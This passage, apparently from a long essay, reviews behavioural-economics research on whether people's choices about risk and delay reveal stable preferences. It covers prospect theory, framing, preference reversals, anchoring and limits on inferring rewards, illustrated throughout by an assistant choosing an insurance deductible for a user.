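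Careless answers can also produce this pattern. Suppose $50 shrinks by 4% at each step, and someone is asked how much remains after one step and after 84. The correct answers are $48 and $1.62. If they answer correctly 70% of the time and otherwise pick a random amount between $0 and $50, their answers will average $41.10 and $8.63. Those averages imply a loss of about 18% per step over one step and 2% per step over 84.

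People's answers to questions about delays had a correlation of 0.34 with their answers to matching "mirror" questions, which involved no waiting. Meier and Sprenger found a correlation only somewhat higher, 0.46, between the same people's choices about real delays in consecutive years. So the mistakes someone makes in a task without waiting are a fairly good guide to how patient they will appear in a task with waiting.

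Enke and colleagues also measured cognitive uncertainty, meaning people's own doubt about whether their answer reflects what they prefer. In a separate experiment with 645 people, subjects expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and gave a different answer 60% of the time when they saw the same question again. In decisions where subjects expressed no doubt and answered consistently, impatience fell only 10% as much over longer delays as it did in the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors account for at least 90% of the fall. The fall was also larger when they made the questions harder by writing the amounts or dates as sums and adding a time limit.

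One kind of present bias remained, as people became less impatient when both payments moved four to six months into the future. This lowered the implied annual discount rate by about 4 percentage points. The equivalent change in the mirrors had the opposite effect, and cognitive uncertainty didn't predict the shift either. So people probably do have a real preference for immediate rewards, but it is weaker than a β fitted to the whole discount curve would suggest. To measure it, the assistant should compare the same wait starting today and starting later, instead of comparing short waits with long ones.

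Doubt is a less reliable sign of error when the choice is risky. Bernheim and colleagues asked people to explain their less confident choices between lotteries. In half of the cases, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky and might turn out badly. Reasons that implied a possible decision-making mistake were top-rated in only 22% of cases. People were also more confident when they chose the safer option. If the assistant discarded every answer its user was unsure of, it would discard mostly risky choices and overestimate the user's caution.

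Doubt and inconsistency don't show that a settled preference exists underneath. Someone may hesitate because they have a discount factor, δ, but can't work out what it implies, or because they have never decided how much next year matters to them. Enke and colleagues allow that people may be unable to rank some streams of payments at all, because combining the amounts and delays is too difficult. For those people, correcting the errors wouldn't reveal a discount factor.

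### What the learner should aim for

The choice between error and taste can decide which insurance policy the assistant buys. The lower deductible costs an extra $100 a year and saves $37.50 a year on average. Suppose the assistant asks its user several times what this protection is worth, on a scale from $0 to the $750 at stake. A user who is indifferent to risk, and answers carelessly 30% of the time, will give an average of

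0.7 × $37.50 + 0.3 × $375 = $138.75

If the assistant mistakes this error for the user's taste, it will buy the lower deductible instead of keeping the higher one, which would save the user $62.50 a year on average.

To tell which is right, the assistant could also ask about a mirror, meaning a guaranteed charge of $37.50 described through boxes. If the user's answers for the mirror also average $138.75, that suggests 30% of them are careless, and the assistant can apply the same correction to the real risk. If the answers for the real risk average $190, the value V behind them satisfies 0.7 × V + 0.3 × $375 = $190, so V is about $111. This user dislikes risk enough to make the lower deductible worth $100.

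This method works only if people make the same errors in both tasks. Suppose the user answers carefully, values the protection at $138.75 and mistakes the mirror for a gamble. Both averages would then be $138.75, and the correction would reduce a real taste to $37.50, leading the assistant to choose the wrong policy. Given what Bernheim and colleagues found, the assistant should state plainly that the mirror involves no risk and check that the user has understood. Conversely, Oprea warns that real lotteries may be harder to value than mirrors, in which case the correction would leave some of the error in.

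The right target also depends on what the assistant is doing. If it is predicting what the user will buy next, it should keep the user's errors in its model, because the user will probably make them again. If it is choosing for the user, it should remove those errors, though someone has to decide which choices count as errors.

Removing the errors from choices about delay doesn't give the assistant a discount factor it can use for a pension. If falling impatience is a mistake, the obvious target is a single discount factor, δ. Enke and colleagues estimated δ at 0.96 a month from people's choices about real delays. That is almost the same as the Boston estimate, and it would also make retirement saving look pointless.

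## Does adding the context restore a stable preference?

A learner could also try to predict the variation in people's choices instead of treating it as error. On the context-dependent view, it could do this with a stable utility function that takes the situation as an input. The best-known example is in Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect theory* (1979), which replaces final wealth with gains and losses, and probabilities with decision weights.

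### A function of gains and losses

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give the value of a sum x, counted from the person's reference point, as

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss

Because of the exponent, each extra dollar matters slightly less the further it is from the reference point, in either direction. The 2.25 is the loss weight, so losing $100 counts 2.25 times as much as gaining $100. A probability p gets the weight

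w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 10% chance of a gain then has a weight of 0.19, and a 90% chance has a weight of 0.71. To value a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, multiply each value by its weight and add the results.

These numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted a possible gain of $202. The students' answers also depended heavily on the reference point. Given an even chance of losing $20 or gaining $50, they wanted the possible gain to grow by $62 if the possible loss grew by $30. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to the outcomes, so that nobody could lose anything, the students wanted the larger gain to grow by only $29 if the smaller one shrank by $30.

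### The $100/$110 gamble again

The loss weight alone removes Rabin's paradox. Suppose, leaving aside the exponent and the probability weights, that a person weights losses by 2. They refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, because the loss counts as 200 and the gain as 110. But they accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount above $2,000. As with Cox and Sadiraj's income curve, they can refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth without being absurdly cautious about large ones.

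The full function also leads to much more sensible insurance advice than the exponential curve, which implied from one $12 warranty that the user would pay $478 a year for the lower deductible. Suppose the user has a value function with the 0.88 exponent and counts both insurance premiums and uninsured damage as losses. The loss weight then applies to both sides and cancels out. For the warranty to be worth $12, a 10% chance of losing $80 must have a weight of about 0.19, which requires a γ of about 0.60. With the same γ, the 5% chance of a claim on the house has a weight of about 0.13, and the lower deductible is worth about $77 a year. It costs $100, so the assistant would keep the higher deductible.

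Researchers in Rotterdam tested this explanation of the paradox on 77 students in 2019. In their experiment, 88% refused an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11. The curvature of utility couldn't explain this, because the students' utility was nearly linear for such small sums. To rule out probability weighting, the researchers found, for each student, the probability at which a gain and a loss carried equal weight, then offered the gamble again at that probability. This time 87% refused. The students' loss weight was about 2, large enough to explain the refusals.

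The researchers then described the same final amounts in two ways. In one version, students received some money and chose whether to risk losing €10 for a chance to gain €11. In the other, they chose between a sure €10 and a chance of €21 or nothing. In the first version, 78% turned down the gamble, compared with 62% in the second. People who cared only about final wealth would have answered both versions the same way.

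This is direct evidence that the reference point affects choices. The researchers also conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of the paradox, which seems too strong, since a majority still turned the gamble down when it involved no apparent loss. They suggest that some students may have taken the sure €10 as their reference point, so that getting nothing felt like a loss. That is plausible, but it means even the researchers couldn't be sure what the students' reference points were.

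### What the learner has to know

Tversky and Kahneman divide a choice into two phases. In the first, called framing, a person forms a picture of the options, including what counts as a gain or a loss. In the second, the person values the options as pictured. The formulas of prospect theory cover only the second phase, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that there is no formal theory of framing. A learner that uses the theory must therefore work out the frame some other way.

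The user's choice of deductible can depend on the frame. The $77 figure was for a user buying a policy for the first time. Suppose instead that they already have the lower deductible and take that as their reference point. If switching to the higher one saves $100 on the premium, they have a 95% chance of ending the year $100 ahead and a 5% chance of ending it $650 behind. The saving is now a gain and the damage is a loss, so the loss weight no longer cancels out. With a loss weight of 2.25, the user would need to save about $188 a year to switch. Their preferences haven't changed, but an assistant that aims to do what the user would choose should buy the higher deductible in the first case and keep the lower one in the second.

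The right loss weight is uncertain too. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists several later estimates, all below 2.25. The lowest is 1.31, from 17 studies of gambles with money. With that weight, the user would switch for a saving of about $115, not far above the $100 on offer.

Researchers don't even agree on what to use as the starting point. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, by Kőszegi and Rabin, notes that they have used what a person has now, what they had earlier and the average payoff of the gamble they chose. Kőszegi and Rabin's own model uses what people expect. If the user has long expected to pay the higher premium, paying it may not feel like a loss. A purchase history records what the user paid, but usually not what they expected to pay.

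The learner also has to identify which choices the user considers together. The person with a loss weight of 2 who refuses the $100/$110 gamble would accept a hundred such gambles offered as a package. Most of the wins and losses cancel out, leaving a 31% chance of losing money overall. On average, the package's possible gains contribute $716 and its possible losses take away $216, which is still only $432 when doubled. If the same gambles arrived one at a time and the person judged each separately, they would refuse them all. An assistant that handles a user's phone, car and home insurance has the same problem, since how cautious the user seems will depend on whether they think about one policy or all three.

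Finally, the weights may not apply outside the domain in which researchers measured them. Tversky and Kahneman note that willingness to bet depends on the source of the uncertainty as well as its degree, and people often prefer to bet on subjects they know well. So a weight that fits a lottery with stated odds may not fit the risk of a burst pipe. Their weighting formula is a good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. A one-in-twenty chance of a claim is at the edge of that range, and a one-in-500 chance of a flood is well outside it. People may greatly overweight probabilities below 5% or ignore them altogether.

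### When the wording changes the choice

Framing effects show how easily the wording of a question can move the reference point. In the standard example, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. But when the same outcomes are described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, most people prefer the gamble.

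Part of this effect comes from what the descriptions leave out. "200 people will be saved" mentions only the good outcome, and "400 people will die" only the bad. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 81 variants of the effect on 906 people online and 521 students, using descriptions that mentioned the good outcomes, the bad ones or both. The positivity or negativity of the wording explained much of the variation in people's choices. DeKay and Dou point out that the usual pattern can become stronger, disappear or reverse depending on the wording.

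Framing still affects people's choices when they see both halves of the description. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 people who closely matched the US population. In the new experiment, 477 people chose between completely described options, compared with 97 in the original. All the earlier effects appeared again, including a framing effect among people who saw complete descriptions. An assistant that always gives both halves would therefore reduce one cause of the problem, but it still wouldn't have a neutral way to ask.

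These results are also hard for theories of framing to explain. The strong influence of wording favours theories in which people sort options into broad categories, such as good and bad, over more mathematical theories. But these category-based theories predict no framing effect when the descriptions are complete. Only a new, rescaled version of one of them fitted all the results.

### Learning the context from data

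Researchers can learn how context matters from people's choices if they have enough of them. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices in 9,831 problems, each with two gambles, more than thirty times as many problems as in the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks with different restrictions. One network could learn any utility curve but had to combine it with the true probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. Another could also learn any probability weighting. The least restricted network saw both gambles at once and could use anything about one when judging the other.

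The table gives the share of new problems in which each model correctly predicted which gamble most people chose.

| What the model could learn | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A utility curve | 81.41% |
| A utility curve and a probability weighting | 82.33% |
| A mixture of two curves and two weightings, chosen by problem | 84.15% |
| Anything about both gambles | 84.81% |

Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other improved predictions more than probability weighting did. The most important effect was that one gamble's possible payoffs changed the value of the other's payoffs. This dependence makes it harder to assign a gamble a fixed utility.

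The mixture model shows what this dependence might look like. It has two utility curves, only one of which shows loss aversion, and two probability weightings, only one of which clearly overweights small probabilities. How much the model uses each one depends on features of the two gambles, such as the best and worst payoffs. It predicted choices almost as well as the unrestricted network. If the model is right, the assistant can't measure loss aversion once and apply that number everywhere, because loss aversion appears only in some choices.

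Context still improves predictions only modestly. A single utility curve for everyone predicted the majority choice in more than four out of five problems, and full context added 3.4 percentage points. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture model to individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, about 8% lower than prospect theory's 0.063.

### Outside the training data

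A later reanalysis found that networks trained on either this dataset or laboratory experiments did not predict the other well. One network, adjusted to fit laboratory choices, had about five times as much error on the online problems as on new laboratory problems. The online choices were closer to 50:50, even when one gamble was clearly better. The reanalysis closed more than half the gap by assuming that about 28% of the online participants guessed and the rest chose more noisily than people in the laboratory. So a network can learn both how its subjects value gambles and how carefully they answered.

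Models that start from a psychological theory seem to predict choices in unfamiliar problems better. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to predict choices in 60 problems that the entrants hadn't seen. Each model's score was the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored about 24. It combined machine learning with BEAST, a theory in which people respond mainly to average payoffs and to the chance of regretting their choice. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15 and came 16th out of 20. On risky choices without feedback, BEAST alone scored 15 and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.

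In a later version of the work, Plonsky and colleagues report that the winning model, now called BEAST-GB, outperforms deep networks on large datasets and predicts well across experimental settings. But using behavioural theory doesn't always improve predictions. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) examined gambles described only in words, such as one said to be consistent but never to offer surprisingly high rewards. Models without any behavioural theory predicted these choices better than models built on one. Insurance brochures combine words and numbers, so it is unclear which result applies to them.

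Language models can cover a wider range of tasks. Centaur, a language model trained on choices from a large collection of psychology experiments, also predicted behaviour in experiments outside that collection, including some on learning from rewards. But its predictions don't separate what a person wants from how the question affected them.

### Could any choice contradict the model?

Suppose the user rejects the lower deductible in March and buys it in April. A defender of the context-dependent view can point to a storm in between, a redesigned website or a bad night's sleep. If the defender may add a new circumstance after every unexpected choice, the function will fit any set of choices, and we learn nothing about the user by calling it stable.

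*How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) illustrates the danger. Seror measured how far a few simple rules could account for each person's choices, and tested whether standard models could reproduce the pattern. In one dataset of 139 people, the test rejected prospect theory for 14% of them. For a model that selected the best of six possible reference points for each person, the rate was only 1.4%. This low rate shows little more than that the model is hard to reject, because a test at the 5% level should reject even a correct model for up to about 5% of people by chance. The reference points it selected may still be people's real ones.

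The best reply is to fix the model in advance and predict choices in new contexts. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, predicting the guaranteed sums that people valued the same as various lotteries. They estimated each model on some groups of subjects and tested it on others. When the training and test data came from the same group, flexible machine-learning methods were slightly more accurate than prospect theory for most groups. For a new group, prospect theory's error would typically be between 1.02 and 2.62 times the lowest achievable error, compared with 1.02 to 6.42 times for a random forest, a common machine-learning method.

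The difference came mainly from unfamiliar lotteries. When all the groups had valued the same lotteries, the methods transferred about equally well. This is encouraging for the assistant, which also has to predict choices unlike those it has seen. It also counters the objection that the theory can fit anything, since a theory with no content would have had no advantage on new lotteries. But Andrews and colleagues only tested predictions from one set of lotteries to another, which is a much smaller step than using someone's choices about headphones to predict their choices about a house.

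Successful prediction also doesn't prove that people have a utility function. In *A Random Rule Model* (2026), Seror treats people as switching between simple rules depending on the gambles they face. One such rule is to avoid the option they might regret more. Someone could follow such rules predictably for years without weighing utilities or having a preference before being asked.

The assistant could test its model in the same way. Before the policy comes up for renewal, it would choose the user's most likely reference point and write down the prediction it gives, $77 or $188. If the user then says the lower deductible is worth $140, the assistant could find a third reference point that produces that figure. But it would have no reason to trust the new model until that model correctly predicted another choice.

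## Does asking the question create the preference?

On the constructed-preference view, a user who says the lower deductible is worth $140 a year may have had no figure in mind until the assistant asked, so a better model might not help. Slovic argues that when people choose among important, complex or unfamiliar options, such as jobs, surgical treatments or gambles, they work out their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list". They use whatever method the task suggests, and different methods can lead to different answers. For example, they might start from a prominent number and adjust it, pick the option that is best on the most important feature, or ignore differences that seem small.

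A defender of the context-dependent view could treat the way of asking as part of the context, and fit one function to choices and another to prices. But if the person had no ranking until they were asked, neither function would show what they wanted beforehand.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs, such as these:

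- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
- **Riskier bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

The students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time.

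No single ranking fits this pattern. Suppose a student chooses the safer bet but would sell it for $4 and the riskier one for $6. If those prices are accurate, the riskier bet is worth more to the student, so they should have chosen it. Changing the utility curve or the probability weights doesn't remove the contradiction if each bet still has only one value. Reversals were less common in a second experiment that asked for buying prices, so imagining that they owned the bets may have raised the students' selling prices, but some reversals remained.

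Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether reporting errors could explain the results. They assumed that each student had one true ranking and misreported it at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. No pair of error rates fitted any of their three experiments. In the first experiment, the model fits best if students priced the bets accurately but chose almost at random. That seems unlikely, because 65% of the students never described a preference as "slight".

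In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money after long instructions, and 11 of them reversed at least once. The experimenters then tried to talk those 11 out of their reversals. In one transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the safer bet three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. An experimenter could sell this student the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet, which the student preferred, and buy that back for 400. The student would lose 150 points each time round without playing either bet. Six of the 11 students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this trick, and two refused to change anything.

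The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). According to Slovic, they listed 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly. The reversals persisted when economists ran the study with stronger incentives.

In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing the riskier bets. They studied people who had priced one bet above a fixed sum and the other below it, and had them choose between that sum and each bet. Many people who had priced the riskier bet above the sum chose the sum over the bet. About 90% of the reversals came from such mismatches between prices and choices, and 10% from circular choices.

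The proposed explanation, compatibility, is that people give more weight to information in the same units as their answer. A price is in dollars, so the $16 prize influences it more than the 33% chance does. As this predicts, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-monetary, such as dinners and cinema passes. This suggests that the assistant's user might focus on the $750 at stake when naming a price for the lower deductible, and on the 5% chance of a claim when choosing between policies. That is an extrapolation, because the experiments used bets with favourable odds.

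Compatibility also affects choices about delayed payments. Tversky and colleagues offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In direct choices, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher immediate cash value on the later one. If utility is proportional to money and discounting is exponential, choosing the $1,600 implies a discount rate above 13.6% a year, and pricing the $2,500 higher implies a rate below it. More than half of the participants gave both answers, and no single discount rate fits both.

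### Random numbers and orderly prices

It is still possible that people have two real sets of weights, one for choosing and one for pricing. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec looked for evidence that people may have no particular value in mind. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better-rated wine above the other.

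The students might not have known what keyboards cost, so in later experiments people priced an unpleasant noise they had just heard. Some were first asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The 10-cent group then demanded about 40 cents on average to hear the noise again, compared with about 60 cents for the 50-cent group. Both groups demanded more for longer noises, in similar proportions. The gap between their prices had not narrowed after nine rounds.

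Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, settle on one when first asked, and then keep their later answers consistent with it. In another experiment, some people considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents as payment for listening to three different noises, while others considered the same sums in reverse order. At the third noise, those who had started at 10 cents still asked for less than the others (45 cents against 63), even though they had just considered 90 cents and the others had just considered 10.

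The starting number made no difference when people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus. So they may have had some real preferences between experiences, and lacked only a rate for converting them into money. A starting number could shift other conversion rates just as easily. People asked first about one minute of noise would on average tolerate up to 82 seconds of it to avoid a nasty drink, compared with 162 seconds for those asked first about three minutes. This matters because the assistant needs rates of this kind to trade money against risk and against delay.

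Later evidence suggests the keyboard result was unusually large. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 measured effects of an initial number (an "anchor") on later judgements. The average effect was large even after correction for publication bias, but it was smaller or absent when the numbers were random or people had incentives to answer carefully, and the keyboard experiment had both features. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) say in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that anchoring is robust in classic estimation tasks, but that studies of preferences have had inconsistent results.

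An assistant would be more likely to show its user a real premium than a random number, and a real premium may well have a bigger effect. But that effect would be weaker evidence that preferences are constructed, since a user can reasonably treat the going price as information about how much protection is worth.

The experiments also show that a consistency test can miss the effect, whatever its usual size. Suppose the user first agrees that a $500 deductible is worth an extra $60 a year, then prices a $250 deductible at $90 and a $100 deductible at $110. The prices are in a sensible order and fit a smooth curve, but the user may only be keeping them consistent with the remembered $60. To check, the assistant would have to start from a different number on another day, after the user had forgotten the first answers.

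### How people might build an answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards too little. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people adjust from an anchor in one direction, so this part of the explanation is doubtful. Weber and Johnson (2009), in *Mindful Judgment and Decision Making*, review the many other psychological processes used to explain choice. Two memory-based theories, query theory and decision by sampling, apply to both risk and delay.

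According to query theory, people decide by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "why keep this?" and "why switch?". The reasons they think of first make opposing reasons harder to recall, so the order of the questions affects the answer. Weber, Johnson and others tested this in 2007 with gift certificates. People discounted the future more when deciding whether to delay a certificate than when deciding whether to get a later one sooner. Those considering a delay tended to think first of reasons to have the certificate now. When the experimenters had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the difference disappeared.

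Query theory could also explain why someone who already has the lower deductible would resist giving it up. Under prospect theory, this user would need to save about $188 a year to switch. According to query theory, the user thinks first of burst pipes and an empty savings account, which makes the reasons for saving on the premium harder to think of. The assistant could first ask the user for reasons to switch. If the user would then switch for $120, a fixed loss weight can't fully explain the resistance.

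In decision by sampling, a theory proposed by Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown, people have no utility curve and judge an amount by comparing it with a few others they remember or can see. Its value is the share of those amounts it exceeds. Suppose that after a year of small purchases the user remembers losing $5, $10, $15, $20, $40, $60, $100, $200, $500 and $2,000. A $250 loss exceeds eight of these and a $1,000 loss exceeds nine, so the $1,000 deductible seems only slightly worse than the $250 one. If the user has just been getting quotes for roof repairs, the ten amounts might instead be every multiple of $100 up to $900, plus $2,000. A $250 loss then exceeds only two of them and a $1,000 loss still exceeds nine, so the $250 deductible seems far more valuable.

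Delays work the same way. If a person remembers waits of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 20, 50 and 400 days, a week's wait starting today is longer than six of them. Adding a week to a four-week wait for a payment takes it from 28 days to 35, which passes no remembered wait. This person will seem impatient about a week's delay that starts now and indifferent to one that starts in four weeks, although they have no discount function.

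Some evidence supports the idea that people judge amounts relative to whatever they are comparing. In a study of household goods that Ariely and colleagues cite, the price difference between a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as big when the same person valued both as when different people valued each. Other theories could also explain that result.

The high correlations between repeated tests of discounting are compatible with the constructed-preference view, because someone who meets the same comparisons in their life from month to month will give much the same answers each time.

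### Can practice reveal a settled taste?

Plott later defended stable preferences with the discovered-preference hypothesis. It holds that people's first answers to unfamiliar questions may be confused, but with practice, incentives and feedback they discover what they really prefer. On this view, people should stop making the reversals as they gain experience.

Market experiments give this some support. According to Slovic, reversals persisted when Knez and Smith let people trade bets, but disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One of these studies, *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996), compared market and non-market settings. Collins and James (2015) describe its result more cautiously, as a reduction in reversals.

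However, people can become consistent without discovering a preference. The student who kept losing 150 points could stop the losses by lowering the price of the riskier bet, raising the price of the safer one, or choosing differently. The student learns to make these answers agree to avoid the penalty, but doesn't learn which of them was right.

A stronger test is to give similar groups different starting points and see whether experience brings them to the same values. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which groups of six to eight students bid for payment to listen to the unpleasant noise. Everyone in a group had first considered the same arbitrary price, either 10 cents or $1. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the low and high groups stayed apart, with average payments of 8 cents and 59 cents per noise. The students seem to have learned from one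 another's bids, which all reflected the same starting price. Plott could answer that 25 minutes is too little practice. That may be true, but his hypothesis is hard to test unless it specifies how much practice is enough.

Even if Plott is right, the assistant's user gets little of the practice that the hypothesis requires. They renew the insurance once a year, make a claim about once in twenty years and retire once, so they have had far less practice at these decisions than at buying headphones.

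### People who choose both gambles

Some people don't settle on one option even when they know they are answering the same question again. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeatedly gave 109 students in Rome the same pairs of lotteries. When the repeats were mixed in with other questions, students switched between lotteries 34% of the time for easy pairs and 38% for hard ones. When the repeats came one after another and were obvious, the rates fell to 20% and 27%. Manghi and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining switching was deliberate, and link it to attention moving between striking features, such as the chance of getting nothing and the chance of the top prize.

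Under expected utility, choosing at random between two lotteries is never better than taking the better one. People might do it anyway because they like the mixture, because their choices are noisy, or because they don't know which lottery they prefer. The last reason would fit the constructed-preference view best.

In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) separated these explanations with an experiment on 900 people. In the first part, participants set the chance of receiving each of two lotteries, for example 70% and 30%. In the second, they divided the chances again, between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made. Someone who liked the mixture should give it a chance of 100% or close to it. Someone with a noisy preference for the first lottery should lean towards that lottery both times. Participants who didn't know what they wanted could skip the question and accept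 a substitute lottery they hadn't seen.

Participants skipped only 10% to 15% of the questions in the first part and mixed the two lotteries in about half of the rest. Of those mixtures, 75% to 80% were consistent with noisy choice, a higher share than random answers would produce, and fewer than 15% were consistent with a real preference for mixtures. Adeney also describes an earlier experiment in which people could mix two sums of money, one plainly larger than the other. More than 70% of their mixtures included some chance of the smaller sum, which suggests that a mixture is often a mistake.

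These results count against treating every mixture as a sign of an unsettled preference, but they don't show that each person has one fixed utility curve. Adeney's category of noisy choice includes models in which a person draws a different utility function each time they choose. The experiment can't distinguish someone who keeps misjudging the gambles from someone whose attitude to risk keeps changing. It may also have missed some undecided people, because skipping a question meant accepting an unknown lottery, and a person with no preference might guess instead. An assistant could make uncertainty easier to admit by letting users answer "I don't know" without giving anything up.

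## What can be inferred from the actions of an inconsistent person?

If asking questions helps to create the answers, an assistant might do better to ask less and watch what its user does, but it can infer the user's preferences from actions only if it knows how those preferences lead to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat that link as a second unknown. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a behavioural model, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. A learner sees only the actions, and many pairs produce the same actions, just as many pairs of numbers multiply to 12.

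### Three explanations for one refusal

Suppose a user turns down a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. They may have a concave utility curve and have followed it correctly. They may feel a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain, and want the assistant to respect that. Or they may care only about the average payoff, which is $5 in their favour, and have misjudged the bet by counting the possible loss double.

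The table shows what the assistant should do for the user under each explanation, both when the gamble is the same and when it is an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $5,000.

| Why the user refused | Lose $100 or gain $110 | Lose $1,000 or gain $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Curved utility | Refuse | Refuse |
| Loss aversion as a taste | Refuse | Accept |
| Miscalculation | Accept | Accept |

The answers for curved utility assume the exponential curve from the warranty example. With such a curve, anyone who rejects the small gamble would also reject any 50-50 bet that could lose them $770 or more, however large the prize.

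The assistant could test for curved utility by offering the user the larger gamble, which only a user with that kind of curve would refuse. But no gamble can separate the other two explanations. Someone who counts losses double because they hurt twice as much will make the same choices as someone who counts them double by mistake. To tell them apart, the assistant needs a view about what counts as a mistake and evidence besides their choices, such as a check like the one Bernheim and colleagues used to see whether people had understood the task.

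### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this doesn't pick out the right one. Three absurd pairs fit any behaviour at all:

- The person wants nothing, and the behavioural model is just a list of what they do in each situation.
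- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Every action is then perfect.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These absurd pairs are also close to the simplest possible. Given the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour, a short program can generate that behaviour by applying the pair's behavioural model to its reward function. Another short program can turn the behaviour into any of the absurd pairs. So none of the absurd pairs needs a program much longer than the simplest pair does.

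A similar argument applies to the pair we would consider correct. If we reverse the sign of every reward and assume that the person pursues the opposite of their reward function, the predicted behaviour stays the same. This adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so a learner that preferred simple explanations would have almost no reason to choose the correct reward function over its opposite. If it chose the opposite, it would work to bring about whatever the person least wanted.

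The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair takes a single character. The results therefore hold only for "reasonable" languages, in which the steps above are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to record the exact size of each bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if this conjecture is false, simplicity still can't rule out the reversed reward function.

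Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when a friend is acting against their own interests.

This problem arises even if preferences are stable. If a user has the same utility curve and biases for life, as the fixed-parameter view holds, a learner that could predict their every action still couldn't separate the curve from the biases.

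### Buying a gym membership

A learner could avoid this problem by assuming a particular behavioural model. For attitudes to delay, the obvious choice is hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, examines what a learner could infer under such a model.

A person can buy a membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home, which has a reward of 0. If they buy it, they can then exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home for 0. If they exercise, they enjoy the benefit in the following period, for a reward of 30. They discount a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + t), so the three stages have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start, the plan to join and exercise is worth

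−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

This beats going home. But once the person has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and the benefit is one period away, so the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Going home is now better. The rewards and the discount function haven't changed, only the person's position in time.

The person's actions depend on how they deal with this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so they join and exercise. A naive person makes the best plan at each moment without expecting to change their mind, so they join and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would skip the exercise and waste the membership fee, so they never join.

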